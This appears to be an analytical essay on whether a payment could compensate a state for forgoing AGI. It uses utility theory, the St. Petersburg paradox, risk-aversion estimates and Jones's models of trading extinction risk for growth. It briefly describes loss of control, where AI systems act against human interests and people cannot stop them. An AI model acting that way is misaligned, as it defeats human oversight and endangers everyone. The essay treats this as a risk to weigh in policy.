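# Diminishing returns to wealth and security for states deciding whether to gamble on AGI

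## The gamble, the offer and the terms needed to price it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it or something beyond it. Some researchers and politicians want governments to hold that work back, because it could bring disaster as well as great wealth. How much a government gives up by doing so depends on what it wants and on whether it ever has enough of it.

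A group of states might make an offer to a government that has a real chance of reaching AGI. If the government stops developing frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) and lets in inspectors, it will receive a large yearly payment, a share of whatever safe technology the others build, and a guarantee of its borders. The government must compare this package with the AGI gamble, which means pursuing AGI with some chance of great gain, some of disaster and some of little change. A finance ministry can put a figure on most of the package but will have much more trouble valuing the gamble, whose best outcomes have no obvious upper limit.

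In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis divide what a leading AI state could share into three categories: resources for developing AI, such as computing power; access to finished systems; and financial proceeds. The leading state could limit access to recipients that adopt common safety rules. Money gives the recipient the most freedom, but it may not satisfy a country that wants to develop the technology itself. The paper is mostly about countries behind the frontier. A state near the frontier loses more by stopping development, so money is probably even less likely to satisfy it.

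The other side's demands vary too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would postpone AI that substantially outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades, and it concedes that signatories would forgo beneficial AI. Most proposals for limits include an end date because of that loss, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). A state should need less in return for accepting a delay than for giving up the technology permanently, provided that it does not fall behind in the meantime.

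The offer described here is hypothetical, but politicians and laboratory heads are arguing over milder versions of it. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" as AI moved towards building itself without human control. He wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The announcement proposes guardrails on development but no payment for stopping. Chatham House, in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), points out that the plan needs the United States and China, the two countries that would probably give up the most through restraint.

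Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also wants a slower pace and American coordination with China. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic would be among the companies that had to stop, which is a reason for some caution about his judgement. Still, a government would hear the same argument from its own defence ministry.

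### What the gamble can bring

The gamble is hard to value because the benefits of success are hard to estimate. In the earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a larger forecast from a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These forecasts concern conditions nobody has seen, so a government would have to decide how far to trust them.

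If a rival builds AGI first, the harm to the losing state depends on what the winner can do with its lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls this outcome a "safe loss", in which the losing state gives up supremacy but survives, and may enjoy some spillover benefits. At the other extreme, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would give one nuclear power such an advantage over another. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

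Loss of control means that AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop them. Unlike the other outcomes, it harms both the state that built the systems and its rivals. In their model, Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of researchers, which disagree widely. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

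Some models count destruction by AIs and defeat by a rival as the same outcome. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using computer hardware to enforce agreements, does this but lists it among the model's faults, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. Correcting the fault makes racing look better in some cases, because a state that races and loses has not lost everything if defeat is survivable.

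Finally, a country might build very capable systems and find that its income and standing change about as much as they would have anyway. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' reason, which is that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production before anyone benefits. This argument is about factories and institutions, so rapid progress in AI systems does not refute it.

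Amodei objects to this framing because it treats AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, when developers and governments can change the odds by how they build. This is right, so a government has several gambles open to it, some slower and more careful than others, and the offer should be compared with the best of them. Even the best is still a gamble unless care can eliminate the risk, and Amodei does not say that it can.

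A state that refuses the gamble while its rivals continue still faces the risks of their success and their accidents. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider the argument that if an opponent is already racing, a state will face most of the dangers whatever it does. They reply that no actor is certain to race and that one state's racing may provoke the other. A state would want a much larger payment to stop alone than to stop along with everyone else, because a general halt also removes dangers it would otherwise still face.

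### Why averaging the money fails

An obvious way to compare a gamble with a sure payment is to put a money value on each outcome, multiply it by its probability and add up the results. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the AGI race, values the prize in roughly this way. The first country or company to deploy AGI gains an economic prize V if the system is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend, and the model gives this a probability π. Otherwise a global catastrophe follows, with a cost that the model also expresses in money, D. Leaving out the cost of investment and any share that goes to the runner-up, deployment has a positive average whenever

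πV > (1 − π)D.

Suppose the prize, V, is ten times as large as the loss from catastrophe, D. The inequality then holds for any π above 1/11, so a state following the rule would deploy AGI despite a 90% chance of catastrophe. If the prize were a thousand times as large as the loss, the state would deploy despite a 99.8% chance. Raising D lowers the risk the state would accept, but under this rule a large enough V can still justify almost certain ruin.

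Mathematicians met this problem in a coin game. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, an encyclopedia entry, traces it to Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1713. A player tosses a fair coin until it comes up heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 |
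| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | $1 |

Each row adds one dollar to the average, and the rows never end, so the average prize is infinite. Someone who went by the average would give everything they owned to play once, even though three games in four pay $4 or less.

No real casino has infinite money. If the casino can pay at most 2²⁰ dollars, a little over a million, the average payout drops to $21. Even then, $12 of the $21 comes from prizes of more than $1,000, which turn up about once in 512 games. This is a fat-tailed payoff, one whose extreme values are likely enough to dominate its average or make it infinite. The payoff from gambling on AGI may well be fat-tailed too. If so, an estimate of its average value in money mostly reflects the estimator's assumptions about a few spectacular outcomes.

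Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, answered in 1738 that people should average the usefulness of the money instead of the money itself. He argued that an extra dollar is less useful the more money a person already has.

### Utility and price

The modern version of Bernoulli's answer uses a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number such that the chooser prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average. For example, suppose a woman in debt holds a raffle ticket with a 50% chance of paying $100,000 and a 50% chance of paying nothing. The ticket pays $50,000 on average. If she scores winning nothing at 0 and winning $100,000 at 100, its average score is 50. If $30,000 would clear her debts and she also scores that at 50, she would swap the ticket for any sure sum above $30,000. $30,000 is therefore the ticket's certainty equivalent, the sure outcome she values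 exactly as much as the gamble.

Her utility is concave, meaning that it rises with money but by less for each equal addition. The first $30,000 does as much for her as the next $70,000. Her utility might also be bounded, meaning that it can never pass some ceiling. Concavity alone does not guarantee a ceiling, because gains can shrink forever and still add up to any total. If no fortune would score more than 120, a coin toss for all the money in the world averages 60 at most, and she does better to take a sure $100,000. The size of the prize no longer matters much because she is close to what economists call saturation, where more of a good adds almost nothing.

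MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, apply the same reasoning to the United States and China. The two countries could agree in advance that whoever reaches superintelligence will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both should want this because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of all of it. The expected share is the same in both cases, so the argument assumes that both governments have concave utility. Someone who thinks that a government wants supremacy for its own sake will reject that assumption.

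Roussel and colleagues make a related assumption: they set the value of a safe win at 1 and allow the loss from a catastrophe to be larger. Because the value of winning is finite, a bad enough catastrophe can always outweigh it. Their result that a moratorium can serve each state's self-interest holds only if the harm from losing control is large enough relative to that value.

### Whose goals, and which

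A state's compensation price is the smallest payment that would make it as well off forgoing AGI as pursuing it. Calculating that price requires some account of what states want. Roussel and colleagues name survival, prosperity and position in the international system. Survival covers two goals, regime survival and security, and a state can achieve one without the other. Regime survival means that the present rulers or political system stay in power. A country can outlast its regime, as Russia outlasted the Soviet Union. Security is a low probability of losing what the state already values, such as its territory and independence. Prosperity is the standard of living at home. Position, or relative power, matters here mainly for its effect on the other three goals, and competition with a rival can make an extra unit of power worth more instead of less.

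Roussel and colleagues treat each state as one rational player, which keeps the mathematics manageable, but actual governments consist of leaders, armed forces, ministries and legislatures with different goals. A payment into the treasury might please a finance minister but do nothing for a ruler who fears a coup. An elected leader may care little for a benefit that arrives after the next election. These decision-makers may also disagree about the odds. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, regardless of what the technology can do. An offer in exchange for restraint therefore has to be good enough, by their own estimates, for the people who have the power to refuse it.

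The raffle works differently if the woman needs a kidney and her ticket gives her an even chance of winning one. She scores the kidney at 500, so the ticket is worth 250 to her. Although that value is finite, she won't sell the ticket for any sum if money without the kidney can never score above 120. The earlier ticket had a cash price because it paid out in cash. AGI might bring a state money, but it might also bring safety from invasion or a longer hold on power, which a foreign payment may not be able to provide.

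The first question is whether regime survival, security and domestic prosperity saturate, so that even an enormous success adds only a limited amount to what a state already has. If they do, the second question is whether a payment can replace the gamble.

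## How diminishing marginal utility gives a huge upside a finite value

The arithmetic is simplest for a government that cares only about national income. Whether security fits on the same scale is a separate matter, but income is enough to show how a prize with no upper limit can have a modest value. Economists usually model diminishing returns with a family of formulas called constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA. It is the most widely used family for fitting utility functions to data, according to Wakker (2008), in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, and it has led to numerous misunderstandings. If income is c, utility is

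u(c) = c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ),

except at γ = 1, where economists use the natural logarithm, ln c.

The risk-aversion coefficient, γ (gamma), sets how quickly extra income loses its usefulness. An extra dollar adds utility in proportion to 1/c^γ, where c is income. At γ = 0 every dollar is equally useful, so the state judges a gamble by its average payoff in money. When income doubles, an extra dollar becomes half as useful at γ = 1, a quarter as useful at γ = 2 and an eighth as useful at γ = 3. Only proportional changes in income matter under this formula, so a rich country and a poor one with the same γ would make the same choice about a gamble that might double or halve their incomes.

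When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. At γ = 2 the formula becomes −1/c, so a state with an income of 1 has a utility of −1. The minus sign doesn't matter, because only differences in utility affect choices. As income grows, utility approaches 0 but never reaches it. Doubling income from 1 raises utility to −1/2, which is half of the possible gain. A tenfold rise gives 90% of the possible gain, and a thousandfold rise gives 99.9%. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, because each doubling of income adds as much utility as the one before.

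### From utility to a sure income

Suppose a gamble gives income c₁ with probability p₁, income c₂ with probability p₂, and so on. Its certainty equivalent is the sure income C that satisfies

u(C) = p₁u(c₁) + p₂u(c₂) + …

Putting the CRRA formula into both sides leaves 1 − γ under every term, where it cancels:

C^(1 − γ) = p₁c₁^(1 − γ) + p₂c₂^(1 − γ) + …

Raising both sides to the power 1/(1 − γ) then gives C. At γ = 1 the same steps give ln C = p₁ ln c₁ + p₂ ln c₂ + …, so C is the product of the incomes, each raised to the power of its probability.

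Now set present national income at 1. A state has a 50% chance of a permanent thousandfold rise, which an economy growing by 30% a year would reach in about 26 years. Otherwise nothing changes. For a state with γ = 2,

1/C = 0.5 × (1/1,000) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5005,

so C is just under 2. The table gives the certainty equivalents for this gamble and three variations on it, all as multiples of present income.

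| Gamble | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% thousandfold rise, 50% no change | 500.5 | 31.6 | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| 50% limitless rise, 50% no change | infinite | infinite | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| 10% thousandfold rise, 90% no change | 100.9 | 2.0 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 50% thousandfold rise, 40% no change, 10% fall to a tenth | 500.4 | 25.1 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

At γ = 2 and γ = 3, replacing the thousandfold prize with an infinite one makes almost no difference, so the chance of getting the prize matters much more than its size.

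If rivals stop too, so that refusing the gamble leaves income at 1, the compensation price is the certainty equivalent minus 1. For an even chance of a thousandfold rise, a state with logarithmic utility would want about 31 times its present national income every year. At γ = 2 it would want its whole national income, and at γ = 3 about 41% of it. These prices are finite, but for a large economy even the lowest is probably more than other countries would pay. If the chance of success is only 10%, the prices at γ = 2 and γ = 3 fall to 11% and 5% of national income, which a group of rich states could at least discuss. All these prices assume that more money always adds utility, however much a state already has.

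A possible loss can make a gamble worse than keeping present income, even when the prize is huge. For a state with γ = 2, the last gamble's total is the sum of 0.0005 for the prize, 0.4 for no change and 1.0 for the fall to a tenth of present income. The 10% chance of loss therefore accounts for most of the total, and C is 0.71. The state would give up to 29% of its income to avoid this gamble. Making the prize infinite would only remove the 0.0005, so C would still be about 0.71.

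A state with logarithmic utility would value the same gamble at 25 times its present income. It would even accept a coin toss between a thousandfold rise in income and a fall to a tenth, because it values that toss at ten times its present income. At γ = 2, however, a roughly 5.6% chance of falling to a tenth is enough to cancel an even chance of limitless wealth. At γ = 3, a 0.5% chance is enough.

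The formula gives unrealistic results when the possible loss is total. For any γ of 1 or more, utility falls without limit as income approaches zero, so a state following the formula would refuse any prize that carried even the slightest chance of zero income. Nobody avoids risk to that degree. Losing control of AI might mean extinction, so the formula fails in the case that worries people most. Models such as the economist Charles Jones's avoid the problem by giving death a finite utility.

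### Why concavity is not enough

Logarithmic utility is concave, so at γ = 1 the certainty equivalent of the first gamble is far below the 500.5 given by plain averaging. But it keeps growing with the prize, because logarithmic utility has no upper bound. An even chance of a millionfold rise is worth 1,000 times present income, and an even chance of a limitless rise is worth more than any finite sum.

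The mathematician Karl Menger showed in a 1934 paper that every utility function without a ceiling has this problem. Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, quotes a clearer version of the argument, published by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951. If utility has no ceiling, some sum of money has a utility of 2, a larger sum has a utility of 4, a larger one 8, and so on. If these sums are the prizes in the St. Petersburg coin game, the game's average utility is infinite, just as the average dollar payout was in the original game. For a state with logarithmic utility, the first four prizes would be about 7, 55, 3,000 and 9 million times its present income.

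Peters argues that Menger made a mathematical mistake. A player with logarithmic utility who had to pay before playing would never spend an entire fortune on a ticket to a game with prizes like these, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. So there is always a finite price at which the player refuses to buy. This argument works for buying a ticket, but a state close to AGI already has one and is being asked to sell it. Peters accepts that the average utility of Menger's game is infinite. No finite income has infinite utility, so no finite payment would persuade the state to give up the gamble.

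A more practical reply is that real payouts are limited, so their utility is finite under any utility function. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) makes a version of this reply and calls the demand for bounded utility "methodologically inapt". The reply is correct, since an economy presumably cannot grow for ever, but it doesn't help a negotiator much. If physics capped income at 10³⁰ times its present level, an even chance of reaching the cap would still be worth 10¹⁵ times present income under logarithmic utility.

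If utility has a ceiling, a gamble with a limitless upside has a finite value unless limitless success is certain. Suppose that utility can approach 100 but never reach it, and that present income gives a utility of 40. If the gamble leaves even a 1% chance of no change, its average utility is at most 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 40 = 99.4. Some finite income also gives a utility of 99.4, so the state would accept that income in place of the gamble.

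The finite value can still be very large. With CRRA utility, a chance p of limitless wealth and no change otherwise is worth

C = [1/(1 − p)]^(1/(γ − 1)).

At γ = 2, a 99% chance of limitless wealth is worth 100 times present income. At γ = 1.1, where utility also has a ceiling, a 50% chance of limitless wealth is worth 1,024 times present income.

### Fat tails

The AGI gamble would really have a whole range of possible gains, and its value depends on how quickly the largest ones become unlikely. A Pareto distribution is a standard model for fat tails. In its simplest form, the chance that income grows by more than a factor of x is 1/x^α, where α is the tail index. A smaller α means that enormous gains are more likely. For γ below 1, the average utility depends on the average of c^(1 − γ), which is

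∫ c^(1 − γ) × αc^(−α − 1) dc = α / (α + γ − 1),

taken over all incomes above 1. The integral is finite only if α is greater than 1 − γ. A state that averages money (γ = 0) therefore needs a tail index above 1, and a state with γ = 0.5 needs one above 0.5.

Logarithmic utility gives a finite value for every Pareto tail. It gives an infinite value in Menger's game because the chance of winning more than x shrinks only about as fast as 1/ln x, which is slower than in any Pareto distribution. With γ above 1, the upper tail cannot make the value infinite.

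| Tail index α | Chance of at least a thousandfold rise | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | infinite | 4 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | infinite | infinite | 7.4 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 50% | infinite | infinite | 22,026 | 11 |

Nobody can measure the tail index of an event that has never happened, and a small disagreement about it can change the gamble's value from finite to infinite. At γ = 0.5, an analyst who puts α at 0.6 would value the gamble at 36 times present income, while one who puts it at 0.4 would get an infinite value. *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) describes the general problem that, under CRRA, whether expected utility exists can depend on the distribution and prior information the analyst assumes. A γ above 1 removes this problem for very high incomes but worsens it for very low ones, where a slightly higher chance of near-zero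 income can drive expected utility to minus infinity.

### Does a rational chooser need a ceiling?

Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, argue that infinite expected utility contradicts the theory's own rules of consistent choice. Suppose a state gives the AGI gamble infinite expected utility, and gives both ruin and its present situation finite utility. Even a tiny chance of taking the gamble then has infinite expected utility, so the state would give up its present situation for a one-in-a-trillion chance of taking it, with ruin otherwise. This breaks an axiom of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory. Under that axiom, roughly, a state that prefers its present situation to ruin would not trade it for near-certain ruin and a small enough chance of something wonderful.

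According to Arrow and Priebsch, the theory can avoid this problem either by excluding gambles with fat tails or by requiring utility to be bounded. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) recounts that Arrow proved in 1970 that any utility function satisfying the conditions of the expected utility theorem has both a ceiling and a floor. In the first edition of his book, the statistician Leonard Savage called bounded utility reasonable but mathematically awkward, apparently without noticing that his own axioms implied it. He corrected this in a footnote to the second edition.

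Arrow's theorem requires utility to have both a floor and a ceiling, and no single value of γ gives CRRA utility both. It has no floor when γ is above 1, no ceiling when γ is below 1, and neither when γ equals 1. Arrow and Priebsch therefore propose functions that have both bounds, and they link these to Arrow's old hypothesis that relative risk aversion rises with income. If that is right, a country would act as if its γ rose as it got richer, and a further thousandfold gain would tempt it less.

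The game theorist Robert Aumann argued for a finite ceiling on utility. Without one, some prize would be so good that a person would give up a long and happy life for a tiny chance of winning it, with death otherwise. The simple averaging rule for racing to AGI has the same defect. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* calls Aumann's argument very convincing but points out a gap in it. If a long and happy life has infinite utility, no prize is good enough to justify the risk, and utility needs no finite ceiling. A government could escape Aumann's argument by putting infinite value on national survival, but then no payment could make up for the slightest extra danger to the country.

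Other theorists reject the requirement of bounded utility altogether. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) shows that a technical condition called truncation-continuity lets the classical theories do without it and still handle normal distributions, or any other distribution with a finite average. Utility therefore has to be bounded only if a theory must rank every conceivable gamble, including Menger's, and a government might reasonably decide that it does not need to rank them all.

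In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) objects instead that a ceiling on utility changes people's values even in finite cases. Someone may believe that each additional happy life adds the same value however many people already exist. With bounded utility, that person would have to drop the belief just to keep infinities out of the mathematics. Ord proposes keeping the infinities and ranking them with the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. A 50% chance of playing the St. Petersburg game is then worth half as much as playing it for certain, instead of the same infinite amount. This means giving up the axiom that Arrow wanted to protect, unless the theory also allows infinitely small probabilities.

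Ord's objection seems right, because a theorem about consistent choice is weak evidence that any actual government stops caring about gains. But his method would not help a negotiator pay a state not to gamble, because an infinite value exceeds every finite payment, even if it can be ranked precisely against other infinities. The negotiator would need evidence that the state's goals saturate.

Arrow and Priebsch note that Menger did not find bounded utility a satisfactory answer. He suspected instead that people underestimate small probabilities. That might explain why nobody pays much to play the coin game, but it helps less with AGI, where a government might put its chance of success at 10% or 50%.

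### Estimates of γ

Estimates of γ for people vary widely. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies, based on how people's spending over time relates to the returns on their investments. The working-paper version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), gives a raw average of about 23 and a median under 4. Much of the gap comes from publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour results that are statistically significant and fit the theory. After correcting for this, Elminejad and colleagues put the average at 1 in the economics literature and between 2 and 7 in finance.

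Even an average of exactly 1 would not justify logarithmic utility. The CRRA formula uses one number for both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. Logarithmic utility sets both at 1, but the working paper cites evidence that the willingness to move spending is only about a third.

Studies of work and happiness also provide estimates of γ. If extra money quickly lost its usefulness, people would cut their hours sharply when their wages rose. Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, applied this reasoning to 33 studies and found an average γ of 1. A value above 2 would require wage rises to reduce work more sharply than any of the studies had estimated. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, used surveys of happiness from over 50 countries and got values between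 1.19 and 1.34. The surveys show how reported happiness rises more slowly as income grows, which is not quite the same as how people choose when they face a risk.

Apart from the finance figures, these estimates of γ are close to 1, where utility begins to have a ceiling and the payment a state would want for holding back is most sensitive to γ. At the two ends of Layard and colleagues' range, an even chance of a thousandfold rise in income is worth about 11 and 6 times present income. Adding a 10% chance of a fall to a tenth lowers these values to about 7 and 3 times, so a state with either γ would still want a very large payment to give up the gamble. A state would give up this second gamble without payment only if its γ were above roughly 1.8. The finance estimates are above 1.8 and the others are below it, so the evidence about people does not settle whether such a state would need to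 be paid at all.

The people in these studies made choices about ordinary changes in income, so applying any of these numbers to a thousandfold change extrapolates further. *Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions* (Suen, 2009) constructs a bounded utility function that matches CRRA exactly except when consumption is very small or very large. Evidence from everyday choices could not distinguish the two functions. A state whose normal budgets fit γ = 1 might therefore have no use for anything beyond a hundred times its present income, or it might always want more.

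Applying them to states is also a guess. Even among individuals, studies of people who own shares tend to find substantially lower risk aversion than studies of the wider population, according to Elminejad and colleagues. A few leaders would decide whether to pursue AGI. They would personally receive little of the extra national income but might lose office, or worse, if the gamble failed, so there is no particular reason to expect their γ to match the average citizen's.

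## What economic models say about accepting AI's risks for its wealth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) weighs faster growth from AI against the risk of extinction. Jones sets the utility of death at zero and adds a constant to the CRRA formula for the utility of being alive, which keeps the loss from extinction finite. The decision-maker in the model is a benevolent planner, an imaginary ruler who wants to maximize the population's total well-being.

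### How long to run the AI

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g for as long as the society runs it, and each year of running it brings a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that everyone is still alive is e^(−δT). The planner chooses T to maximise the chance of survival times the utility of consumption:

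e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

In this simplified model, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and consumption stays constant afterwards. Population size and the planner's discount rate multiply the value of every option by the same factor, so neither affects the choice.

One more year of AI raises consumption by g but brings a probability δ of losing everything. To put the two in the same units, Jones expresses the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

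v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)),

where u′(c) is the utility of one extra dollar. The planner should keep the AI running while g is greater than δ × v(c), and stop when v(c) = g/δ.

A typical US estimate of the value of a 40-year-old's life is about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average annual consumption of $40,000. Jones therefore sets v, the ratio of the value of a year of life to annual consumption, at 6 for Americans today. With 10% yearly growth (g) and a 1% yearly risk of extinction (δ), g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

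With logarithmic utility, v rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, with a cumulative extinction risk of about one in three. At γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of its present level, and v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%. The planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. At γ = 3, consumption rises by 27% before the planner stops, and the risk is 2%.

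If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5 and the planner never starts, because in this model starting is worthwhile only if growth is more than six times the yearly risk. γ affects only how long to run the AI. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but with logarithmic utility the planner runs the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and not at all if it is 2%.

Jones also points out that poorer people would accept more risk, because extra consumption benefits them more. In a country half as rich as the United States, with the same utility function and γ = 2, a year of life would be worth only 2.5 years' consumption. At a yearly risk of 2%, that country's planner would run the AI for over five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction. An American planner would accept no risk, but Americans would die in the extinction too.

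### A single gamble on limitless wealth

In Jones's second model, which is closer to the AGI gamble, a society adopts AI once and faces the whole extinction risk immediately. If it survives, it grows faster forever. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a 1% yearly chance of dying. The table shows the highest one-time extinction risk at which the planner would still adopt AI.

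| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing. At γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points. In Stanford GSB Insights' *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024), Jones says 10% annual growth would be "just as good as a singularity", a moment when growth becomes infinite.

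This is because Americans are already close to the maximum utility. At γ = 2, their present utility is 6 and the maximum is 7, so unlimited wealth would raise the value of being alive by only a sixth. If the economy would otherwise stand still, that gain would justify a risk of extinction of up to one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half the gain without AGI, which halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, the 7.1% in the table. A government that expects healthy growth without AGI therefore loses less by forgoing it.

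Jones published the journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), a year later. Slides from Jones's 2025 talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, summarise the paper's results for 10% growth. The acceptable risk is still 33% with logarithmic utility (γ = 1), but it is "2% or less" at γ = 2 or 3, compared with 4.9% and 1.9% in the working paper. The sharp drop between γ = 1 and γ = 2 appears in both versions and is more reliable than any single percentage.

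### When AI also lengthens lives

The right-hand columns of the table suppose that AI also halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk at γ = 2 or 3 jumps to between 26% and 31%. Longer life and the risk of extinction are measured in the same units, since a person who dies of cancer and a person killed by AI both lose the rest of their life. The ceiling on the utility of consumption does not limit the benefit of living longer.

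Jones discounts future well-being at 1% a year plus the death rate. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more even if nobody gets any richer. That gain alone justifies an extinction risk of up to 25%, because a 75% chance of a future worth a third more has the same expected value as the original future. So most of the 29% in the table comes from longer lives, and very little from wealth.

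The contrast is starker when future generations are given more weight. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. Jones concedes that in the model, a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than the table shows.

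The exception also means that money alone may not persuade a planner to give up AI. At γ = 2, Jones's assumptions give the future a total score of 325 without AI. Limitless wealth without AI would raise the score to 350, while AI that brings 10% growth and halves mortality would raise it to 458. If that AI carries a 10% risk of extinction, its average score is 412, so the planner would still choose it over limitless wealth. Limitless wealth would persuade the planner to give up the AI only if the risk was above about 24%, and above 29% the planner would give it up without compensation. An offer that included medical advances would be more persuasive, because the planner gains more from lower mortality than from wealth. Jones's slides raise the possibility of concentrating on narrow AI, for example in medical research.

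For a government, the equivalent of a longer life is a longer hold on power or a smaller chance of conquest. If rulers care only about staying in power, discount the future at 1% a year and face a 5% chance of losing power each year, they can expect the equivalent of about 17 years in office after discounting. If AGI cut that yearly chance to 1%, they could expect 50 years, so they would accept up to a two-thirds chance that the attempt destroyed them at once. Rulers with the same preferences who face a yearly chance of only 0.1%, which AGI would halve, would accept only a risk below 5%.

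These probabilities are invented, but the difference between the two regimes does not depend on their exact values. A secure government has little to gain from this exception, and an insecure one has a great deal. National income is not part of the calculation, so a payment would help only if it made the rulers safer.

### Later estimates

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put a similar choice to a benevolent planner. Without an AI takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year. After a takeover, it grows much faster if the AI's goals match those of humans, but everybody dies immediately if they do not. If the faster growth is 30% a year and the discount rate is 3%, the planner accepts a 45% risk of extinction under logarithmic utility, 0.28% at γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% at γ = 2.

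The last figure is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%, mainly because the two models value life differently. Growiec and Prettner assign life zero value at subsistence consumption, and their results are consistent with present consumption of about 47,000 times that level. At γ = 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Nobody behaves as though life were worth that much, so Jones's estimate of a few per cent seems a better guide. In both models, tolerance for risk falls sharply once γ rises well above 1.

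In the paper behind the 2025 talk, Jones assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much a society should spend on making it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head. Jones's main case has a 1% risk of extinction within ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if people care nothing for future generations.

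Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

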